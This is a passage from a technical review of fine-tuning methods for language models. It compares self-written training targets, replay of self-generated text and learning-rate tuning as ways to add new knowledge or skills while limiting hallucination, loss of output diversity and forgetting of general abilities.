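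The results on real facts are less encouraging. Before training, the 4B model correctly answered 3.4% of 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a collection of obscure factual questions. After one pass over them, it answered 18.8% correctly with gold answers but only 10.5% with mixed targets. General ability fell to 26.6 with gold answers and 76.2 with mixed targets. Mixed targets therefore preserved general ability well but raised accuracy only about half as much. Dropping the questions that failed every retry may explain some of the smaller gain in accuracy.

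*MixSD* attributes the better retention to a lower share of very improbable tokens. In the gold answers about invented facts, the base models gave 27% to 42% of the tokens a probability below 0.034%. In the mixed targets with $\lambda = 0.3$, the share was 3% to 8%. But the mixed targets are much longer, and for the 4B model on the smaller set of facts, the number of such tokens rose from 572 to 1,492. Mixing mainly surrounded the improbable tokens with familiar ones, which gives each improbable token less weight if the loss is averaged over all tokens.

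#### Whether new facts lead to invention

Training a model on facts it doesn't know can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could answer reliably and 8,000 it never answered correctly. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before training peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

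The damage depended on how much the new names resembled real ones. Kaplan and colleagues made fictional place names from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and assigned each to a country. Training on a million of them lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points. When random identifiers replaced the names, accuracy fell by at most four points.

To explain this, they treat the model as a memory that links a vector $k$ for each subject to a vector $u$ for its answer. A training step on a new subject with answer $a$ changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject by

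$$\delta_y = \eta\, \langle u_y, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle\, \langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}} \rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is large when the two subjects have similar vectors. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan.

Rephrasing changes neither the new name nor its answer, so it probably leaves much of this interference in place. That may be one reason rephrasings barely helped in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the base models knew few of the facts. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and froze a copy of it. They then trained on the gold answers with a penalty on the KL divergence from that copy. This reduced the drop from 15 points to about two, and the model learned nearly as many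 new facts as without the penalty. A developer who wants the model to learn only the form of the answers can instead train just the attention layers. With this method, the model learned only 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the known ones.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found that the harm from training on new facts depends on how they are mixed with known ones, as well as on their number. They used invented biographies with four kinds of fact, such as a person's university and year of birth. When all the training examples of one kind were new to the model, its accuracy on that kind of fact fell by more than half, even for people it had already learned about. A small share of new facts reduced accuracy much less when the training data still included known facts of the same kind.

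This is a good reason to keep questions the model can already answer, although it has little to learn from them. S3FT keeps them by default, but it can't help when a whole category is new, such as a company's product codes. In Dang and colleagues' experiments, it helped to add known facts from elsewhere late in training.

Sometimes the damage is easy to see. After the smallest Qwen3 model was trained on a larger set of invented facts with gold answers, half of its MMLU errors contained invented names from the training data, and nearly all the others were template answers without reasoning. With mixed targets, most errors were ordinary mistakes. To check for damage, a developer can search unrelated answers for names from the training data, and can test the trained model on questions about similar subjects that the base model answers reliably. Training may be unnecessary if the product can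 supply the facts in its prompt. When the prompt contained the relevant facts among 50 others, Qwen3 models without fine-tuning answered 84% to 100% of the questions correctly.

### Hard questions

S3FT accepts the model's own answers mostly on easier questions, so the targets that change the model least are rarest on the harder questions, where it has the most to learn. An average acceptance rate doesn't show this, so it helps to group the questions by how often the base model solves them and count each kind of target in each group.

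Sampling more answers takes a lot of compute and helps only to a limited extent. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on programming problems that the model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The paper compared ordinary samples with samples written to follow different approaches. To produce the latter, the model first listed several approaches to the problem, then received one of them as a hidden instruction and wrote a solution as if the idea were its own. The table gives the percentage of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts, averaged over the hard problems in two benchmarks it had not trained on.

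| Training data | Solved in eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.9 |
| Correct answers from 4 ordinary samples per problem | 1.1 |
| Correct answers from 64 ordinary samples per problem | 1.8 |
| Correct answers from 4 different approaches per problem | 7.6 |
| Only the incorrect answers from 4 different approaches | 5.4 |

Drawing sixteen times as many ordinary samples barely helped, probably because most of them repeated the same approach. Even incorrect solutions were better training data when their approaches varied. These results don't justify dropping the judge, because correct solutions still did better and all of the success rates are low. But S3FT could have the model try varied approaches before showing it the gold answer. A hint about the approach reveals much less than a complete solution, so the resulting text should depend less on information the model won't have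 later.

### Loss of variety after one round

Training on a model's own answers could also make its later answers more alike. Researchers often test for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves each of two questions half the time. After training, it always solves the first and solves the second 10% of the time. Average accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, but average pass@16 falls from almost 100% to 91%.

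*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) points out that pass@k on any one question depends only on how often a single attempt succeeds. A model that always writes the same correct solution scores the same as one that alternates among ten correct ones, so measuring variety requires comparing the answers themselves.

In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct once on five of its own unchecked solutions per programming problem. When the model had written the five independently, pass@100 changed by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points on three benchmarks, and the programs varied in structure about as much as before. This fits the earlier derivation, in which training on unfiltered samples changes nothing on average. When each prompt included the earlier solutions and asked for a different one, pass@100 rose by 11 to 13 points and the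 programs became far more varied, but accuracy on a single attempt fell by 2 to 6 points.

One round can even increase both accuracy and coverage. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained six models on their own unchecked solutions to about 10,000 programming problems, usually with one solution per problem. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and pass@5 on hard problems rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. Zhang and colleagues changed the temperature and excluded improbable tokens during sampling, so the samples differed from the model's unaltered distribution and the model could learn from them. They argue that this removes stray tokens where only one continuation is right and keeps alternatives where several would work. Adjusting the temperature of the original model recovered little of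 the gain.

How correct answers are selected can do more harm than the training itself. Rath and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the shortest of its correct answers to each of 1,500 GSM8K problems. Its score on the hardest MATH problems fell by 3 to 3.5 points, whether it had one, two or four attempts. This happened even though its token probabilities became slightly more spread out, which normally suggests more variety. The preference for short answers is a likely cause, given what happened to the reasoning model, but the study did not test randomly chosen correct answers for comparison.

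On-policy methods with a better-informed teacher risk making the model's answers less diverse. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these methods, cites a case in which Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.9% to 73.4% while its pass@16 fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) attributes the drop to the teacher's prompt, which contains one sampled correct answer, so the teacher favours attempts that resemble it.

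The evidence on S3FT itself is indirect. The one-round experiments with stored answers used random sampling, whereas Gupta and colleagues used greedy decoding, so those experiments may underestimate how much S3FT narrows a model's answers.

### Many rounds

When each new version of a model writes the training data for the next, small changes can build up. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) describes how hard questions become rarer in the training data with each round, because the model seldom produces correct answers to them. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) cites earlier work in which repeated rounds reduced variety in words and sentence structures more than in meaning.

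The effect on word variety depends on the sampling temperature. Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own text for nine rounds. At a temperature of 1, the number of different words in samples of equal length fell by 43%, but the most common words also became less dominant, so a single diversity score can show a loss or a gain depending on which change it measures. Variety fell on both measures at 0.7 and rose on both at 1.25.

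Some reports of rapid collapse may have a technical cause. *Break Step* (2026) traces a fast loss of variety to how vLLM, a widely used program for generating text, handles random seeds. If a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every request receives the same random draws, and reusing the seed repeats those draws in each round. With a new seed each round, or a separate seed for each request, two models kept nearly all of their variety through three rounds. Slow drift remained, and three of five models eventually wrote incoherent text while their diversity scores stayed high.

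Unlike S3FT, these studies of drift did not filter the text for correctness. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) filtered the samples in each round with a strict test that runs the generated code, and every round brought a further gain. Eight samples per task with the strict test gave better results than 32 with a looser one, which adds to the earlier case for a strict judge. A developer who regenerates S3FT's targets between epochs should also use a separate seed for each request, and check after each round whether the model's own answers are still accepted for any of the questions that the original model found hard.

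## Comparison with lower learning rates and with replay

Self-written targets require extra generation, a judge and an audit of that judge. A simpler remedy is to keep the gold answers and either lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, or add text that the model has written on other subjects (replay). Many of the experiments described so far may make standard SFT look worse than it needs to, because they used one fixed learning rate for it or chose its settings based only on the new task.

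### Similar gains with very different forgetting

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* shows how much the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples averaged over before each update) matter. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different values of each, for two epochs, on the tool-use data from Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. "General" is the average of six benchmarks, including IFEval.

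| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | General | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 |
| Standard SFT | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 |
| Standard SFT | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 |
| On-policy SDFT | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 69.1 |

The two SFT settings differ by one point on tool use, which is one question out of 97, but by nine points on general ability. A developer who chose between them on tool use alone would pick the first setting and conclude that standard SFT causes severe forgetting.

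Lin and colleagues (2026) had already shown in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* that smaller learning rates can reduce the loss of general ability while keeping a comparable gain on the new task. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) had also studied how learning rates affect forgetting and proposed an explanation.

In very small models, a low learning rate helps preserve old abilities even when the model learns the new material equally well. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with six million weights on English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until all had reached the same loss. Models fine-tuned at lower rates had forgotten less English, although the benefit levelled off as the rate fell. At low rates, the number of steps needed was inversely proportional to the rate, so fine-tuning at a tenth of the rate took ten times as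 many steps.

A lower learning rate limits the change in the model by shrinking every update by the same factor, whether the target token corrects a mistake or only uses an unfamiliar word. Self-written targets limit the change by removing most of the updates toward unfamiliar words. They could therefore still have an advantage after the developer has tuned the learning rate, but only an experiment can show how large it is.

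### Tuning for gain and retention together

To compare methods fairly, the researchers behind *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* chose the settings with the highest joint utility, which is the change in accuracy on the new task plus the change in average general ability:

$$U = \Delta_{\text{new}} + \Delta_{\text{general}}$$

In the table above, the first SFT setting has a utility of 26.1 − 10.7 = 15.4 and the second has a utility of 25.1 − 1.4 = 23.7, so the rule selects the second.

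They tried 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size for standard SFT. For on-policy SDFT, they also tried two speeds for updating the teacher, which made 42 combinations. The new tasks were chemistry questions, tool use and US bar exam questions. They added mathematics and two safety tests to the measure of general ability, which now covered nine areas. The table shows the gain on the new task and the drop in general ability, in percentage points, for the settings with the highest joint utility.

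| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: drop | On-policy SDFT: gain | On-policy SDFT: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.8 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The two methods performed about equally well on science and tool use. On the bar exam, the model learned more and forgot less with on-policy SDFT. Much of the difference in forgetting was in mathematics, where accuracy fell by 19 points after standard SFT and by 2 after on-policy SDFT. A Qwen model with 14 billion weights showed the same pattern on the bar exam, with a gain of 19.9 and a drop of 5.3 after standard SFT, and a gain of 24.6 and a drop of 3.0 after on-policy SDFT.

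Choosing settings by the new task alone, rather than jointly with general ability, would have gained standard SFT another 2.2 points on science but lost it another 7.1 in general ability. On the bar exam, it would also have gained on-policy SDFT only another 0.1 points and lost it another 3.1 in general ability.

Instead of weighting both changes equally, a developer may prefer to set the largest acceptable drop and maximise the gain within it. With a limit of two points on the bar exam, standard SFT gained 7.3 points and on-policy SDFT gained 8.6. With a limit of three points, the gains were 7.3 and 18.5, so whether on-policy SDFT justifies its extra compute can depend on one point of tolerance.

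#### Where the losses appear

Most of the forgetting was on tests that require the model to write an answer, namely instruction following, code, mathematics and the two safety tests. At the highest learning rate, scores on these fell by 20 to 49 points, compared with 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag. The S3FT experiments used only multiple-choice tests, so they probably understated the damage from both kinds of target.

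Averages over abilities also hide losses. The best SFT setting for science lowered the average score by only 1.4 points, but IFEval fell by 9.0 points while the code score rose by 5.8. On-policy SDFT lost 15.6 points on IFEval in the same comparison. Either drop would be a problem for a product that must follow instructions exactly.

### How far a lower learning rate goes

The study also reran four comparisons from *Retaining by Doing* in which standard SFT had caused far more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The new SFT runs used learning rates five to ten times lower and batches four to eight times smaller. A negative drop means that performance improved.

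| Model and new task | SFT, original settings: gain | Drop | SFT, new settings: gain | Drop | GRPO: gain | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 9.3 | 33.0 | 12.1 | −0.6 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 22.6 | 25.9 | 18.2 | 1.6 | 21.4 | 2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 4.3 | 24.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 26.3 | 20.8 | 24.6 | 3.9 | 21.6 | 0.3 |

The new settings removed most of the forgetting in every case and also increased the gain on MMLU. But on IFEval they reduced the gain, and GRPO still preserved the 1B model's abilities better. The researchers chose new settings for SFT in each case but did not retune GRPO, so the comparison favours SFT.

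These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding in *Retaining by Doing* that models learned less of the new task at a lower learning rate. The models in that run trained on their own correct answers, which contain less to learn than answers from a 70-billion-weight model. Batch size may also matter, because smaller batches give more updates per epoch. These differences don't entirely resolve the conflict, though. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, a third epoch at a low rate added only a little to the gain on science, which remained smaller than the gain from two epochs at a higher rate.

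Developers also can't simply copy a learning rate from another project, because a rate that is safe for one dataset can be harmful for another. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) trained three models of three to four billion weights each on short factual answers at a rate of $10^{-5}$, the same rate at which Qwen lost only 1.4 points after learning tool use. These models lost an average of 28 points. The gold answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the models' usual answers to general instructions. After training, the median answer to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. *InstructReplay* did not try lower rates for standard SFT, so a better setting may exist.

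On-policy SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates than standard SFT. As the rate rose, its forgetting went from mild to severe more gradually, and it usually forgot less at the highest rates. This helps developers who can afford only a few training runs. But the researchers estimate that on-policy SDFT training costs 1.9 times as much as standard SFT, and the difference could pay for more tuning.

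*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* tested only on-policy SDFT and did not test low-rank adaptation, which Gupta and colleagues used for S3FT. It therefore does not show how S3FT or rewrite-SDFT would compare with equally well-tuned SFT. It does show that a comparison at one learning rate can greatly exaggerate the benefit of any method against forgetting. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, S3FT reduced the average loss of general ability by 1.7 to 3.3 points, which is less than the difference between the two SFT settings for tool use. Better settings for SFT on gold answers might therefore have achieved as much, though better settings might equally have improved S3FT.

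### Replay of self-generated text

S3FT's targets all concern the new task, while replay covers other subjects. Before fine-tuning, the model writes a collection of general text, and training combines two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the gold answers. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, is either the SFT loss on the model's own text or the KL divergence from the base model's token probabilities along that text.

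Replay needs no correctness check, because it is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. The replay loss has no effect on the first update on average, by the derivation for unfiltered samples. Once the task data has moved the model away from its base, training on the same replay text moves it back toward the base.

#### Text written without a prompt

Marek and colleagues sampled general text from the model without giving it a question. They pretrained a model with 205 million weights on web text and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. Replay with a KL penalty prevented most forgetting, and the model's own samples worked as well as real pretraining data. In the experiments with English and Spanish, replay also allowed high learning rates without much forgetting, so the model reached the target loss sooner.

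Replay worked less well when a model had little spare capacity. A model with six million weights trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model of the same size trained on 20 tokens per weight could learn it without that loss. Developers often train small open models on very large amounts of text, so this limit could matter in practice, though nobody has measured it here for models of a useful size.

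Their one test on an instruction-tuned model used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. They gave the model only the marker that opens a document, and it wrote text resembling its pretraining data. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Ordinary SFT on another model's pretraining data increased forgetting, probably because the model had to learn a new style as well as a new task. These benchmarks don't measure whether the model could still write good answers.

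#### Self-dialogues

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Yourself*, had models write both sides of a conversation. Most models received only the marker that opens a user's turn, wrote a question, and then answered it. The training set combined 10,000 examples from five language tasks, such as translation and summarisation, with 10,000 self-written dialogues. The table shows average scores for five Llama and Qwen models after fine-tuning that updated all their weights. UltraChat is a public collection of dialogues written by other models.

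| Training data | New tasks | GSM8K | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base models) | 12.9 | 56.2 | 58.7 | 60.1 |
| Task data only | 48.9 | 44.0 | 28.2 | 59.0 |
| Task data and UltraChat | 50.3 | 51.5 | 43.5 | 59.7 |
| Task data and self-dialogues | 51.0 | 54.5 | 49.0 | 60.0 |

Self-dialogues protected general ability better than UltraChat and did not reduce the gain on the new tasks, but the protection was uneven. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's IFEval score fell from 44.6 to 25.1 with self-dialogues, compared with 0.7 without them. All of these runs used a fixed learning rate of $10^{-5}$, so a lower rate might have prevented some of the forgetting without replay.

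Two further experiments used Llama 3 8B with low-rank adaptation. In the first, Sun and colleagues changed which model wrote the dialogues. GSM8K accuracy was 65.6% without dialogues, 74.2% with dialogues from Llama 3 8B itself, 72.8% with dialogues from the much larger Llama 3 70B, and 62.4% with dialogues from Qwen2.5 7B. Using the stronger Llama model therefore brought no improvement, and using a model from another family lowered accuracy below the level without dialogues. In the second experiment, they removed every dialogue that involved mathematics, logic or code, about 5% of the total. Accuracy was still 73.7%, so the benefit did not come mainly from practice in arithmetic. Preserving the model's usual way of answering seems to have been enough, which also supports the idea behind S3FT.

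Replaying more dialogues generally improved retention, but performance on the new tasks fell sharply when there were more than 1.25 dialogues per task example.

#### Answers to general instructions

Shi and colleagues provide the most direct comparison between replay and self-written targets. They first had each of three models answer 9,600 general instructions, split equally among instruction following, academic subjects, mathematics, code and translation, and saved the answers. They then trained each model on 9,600 questions and answers about new facts, from either technical documents or biomedical articles published in 2026. Training included one saved answer for each of these questions, with a KL penalty of weight 0.25.

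The table shows averages over the six combinations of model and subject. The gain is the increase in the percentage of correct answers to questions about the new facts. The decline is the average drop in score across five general benchmarks, where a benchmark that improved counts as zero.

| Method | Gain | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Gold answers | 15.2 | 28.1 |
| Gold answers with a KL penalty on the same text | 14.0 | 20.6 |
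| Rewrite-SDFT | 12.7 | 11.5 |
| On-policy SDFT | 8.5 | 14.2 |
| *RAFT* | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Gold answers and replay of unprompted text | 15.6 | 9.2 |
| Gold answers and replay of the instruction dataset's answers | 15.7 | 7.5 |
| Gold answers and replay of own answers, SFT loss | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| Gold answers and replay of own answers, KL penalty | 15.5 | 2.4 |

Replaying the model's own answers reduced forgetting much more than rewriting the gold answers did, and the model learned more facts. The choice of text to replay mattered more than the form of the loss. IFEval scores still fell 14 points when the model replayed unprompted text, which Marek and colleagues used, but less than 3 points when it replayed answers to instructions. The KL penalty on the gold answers helped little, because it constrained the model only on the short answers it was learning to give.

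The comparison favours replay in one respect, because Shi and colleagues tuned the weight and schedule of replay on two of the six combinations but did not tune the other methods, and every method that trained all the weights used the same learning rate. Replay still did best on the four combinations not used for tuning. The results were closest for Qwen3-4B on technical documents, where rewrite-SDFT gained 0.6 points more than replay and declined by 2.3 points more, a difference that could be noise. When Shi and colleagues repeated the training of replay, rewrite-SDFT and *RAFT* three times, replay had the best average balance of gain and decline in all six cases.

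Rewrite-SDFT prevented 59% of the decline here, but almost none in the earlier *RAFT* experiments by an overlapping team, which also taught new facts to small models. Target length may be part of the reason, since the rewritten answers in the later study averaged between 40 and 142 tokens, longer than the gold answers. But longer targets can't fully explain good retention. Replay of the dataset's answers kept the length of the models' mathematical solutions close to normal, yet mathematics scores fell by 4.3 points, compared with 0.2 for the models' own answers.

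The general instructions covered the same kinds of ability as the benchmarks, and the study included no safety tests. Replay might do less to preserve abilities that the instructions leave out. One way to cover safety is to mix self-written safety examples into the fine-tuning data, as Fang and colleagues did.

Saved answers about general subjects can also be reused for every later task, whereas S3FT requires new targets for each dataset. But replay makes each training run longer. In this study it doubled the number of examples per step and added about ten times as many tokens as the domain answers contained. Training on the biomedical facts took 1.6 to 2.2 GPU-hours with replay and 0.7 to 1.0 with rewrite-SDFT, not counting the time to generate the texts.

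#### A mixture at 120 billion weights

In *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson (2026) used replay on a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion weights. He fine-tuned it on about 116,000 examples to improve its Welsh, its knowledge of British culture and its use of a computer terminal. He describes 22% of the examples as on-policy, but judging by the counts, this seems to include 15,000 from the base model's original training data. About 10,000 examples, or 9%, were general answers and reasoning that the base model wrote for replay.

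Without reasoning, accuracy on a Welsh version of MMLU rose from 56.0% to 61.3%, and the IFEval score rose from 79.9% to 81.0%. With reasoning, the GSM8K score rose from 93.6% to 94.0%. On a safety benchmark, the share of harmful tasks the model completed fell from 78.6% to 73.4% without reasoning and from 55.4% to 53.8% with it.

The run shows that a large model can learn new skills this way without losing these abilities, but it does not show that replay was responsible. Drayson trained no version of the large model without replay, and he also used low-rank adaptation, a single epoch and a learning rate of at most $10^{-5}$. In trial runs on a model with four billion weights, the IFEval score fell from 88.7% to 86.1% without self-written replay and to 88.2% with it. The GSM8K score fell from 85.8% to 81.7% without replay and to 81.1% with it. Other settings also changed between these runs,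 and Drayson warns against reading them as controlled comparisons.

### Using replay and self-written targets together

A developer can use S3FT and replay in the same training run, because S3FT determines the answers to the new task's questions and replay adds text on other subjects. Shi and colleagues did not test this combination, but Jupiter-N includes a small example of it. For 2,000 questions about the model's identity, the base model wrote the answers with the necessary facts in its prompt, and the training examples omitted that prompt.

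Combining self-written targets with replay may not add much where replay alone works well. In the experiments on new facts, replay left a decline of only 2.4 points, while rewriting the gold answers lowered the gain by 2.5 points, so gold answers with replay are the better starting point for such data. Self-written targets are more useful when the model can already answer many of the questions, or when terse gold answers would teach it to skip its working on the new task itself. Replaying general text does not prevent this skipping, because the task loss still rewards the terse answers.

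### A test protocol

A developer can test whether self-written targets are worth the effort by training four models: one on gold answers alone, one on gold answers with replay, one on S3FT targets alone, and one on S3FT targets with replay. Comparing them also shows whether the two remedies together help more than either alone.

1. Set aside validation and test questions for the new task and for every general ability. Use the first set to choose settings and the second to report results. The tool-use data was too small to split, so in that case the researchers chose settings on the same 97 questions they reported.
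2. Give all four methods the same range of learning rates and batch sizes. For training all the weights, rates from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ and batches of 16, 32 and 64 are a reasonable range. Low-rank adaptation usually needs higher rates.
3. Before looking at any results, fix the selection rule. The joint utility is one option, and the highest gain within a stated limit on the drop is another.
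4. Measure general ability mainly with tests in which the model writes its answers, such as instruction following, mathematics and code. Include harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful. Report each test separately.
5. Train each chosen setting with at least three random seeds. On tool use, the scores of three identical SFT runs had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The difference between two such three-run averages would have a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a lead of one or two points would mean little.

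A full search with 21 settings, three seeds and four methods takes 252 training runs. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* describes a search that needs fewer runs. It starts with the smallest batch and the middle learning rate. If general ability drops by more than two points, it tries a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one, halving the remaining range each time. It then tries a larger batch at the best rate, and continues only if the joint utility improves. For standard SFT, this search tested four settings per task instead of 21. It found the best setting for science and tool use, but for the bar exam it chose a setting with joint utility 2.7 points below the best. Testing four settings per method would reduce the 252 runs to 48.

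Choosing settings can also take fewer tests. Most general abilities rose and fell together, so three benchmarks were enough: MMLU, MATH and WildGuardTest, which tests how a model handles harmful requests. The researchers picked these three using the science data, and the three then led to the same choices as all nine tests for both methods on tool use and the bar exam. The final models still need all nine tests, because the three can select good settings and still miss a loss in one ability.

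The length of a model's answers is a more promising warning sign of forgetting than the size of the weight change or the training loss. Those two are easy to measure, but neither distinguished the runs with severe forgetting from the others. Across 60 fine-tuned models, Shi and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 between how much of their usual length the answers kept and how well scores held up on three general benchmarks. A developer can generate answers to a few dozen general prompts early in each run, compare their median length with the base model's, and stop the run if the answers have become much shorter.

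The S3FT targets do not depend on the learning rate or batch size, so the developer needs to generate and check them only once for the whole hyperparameter search.
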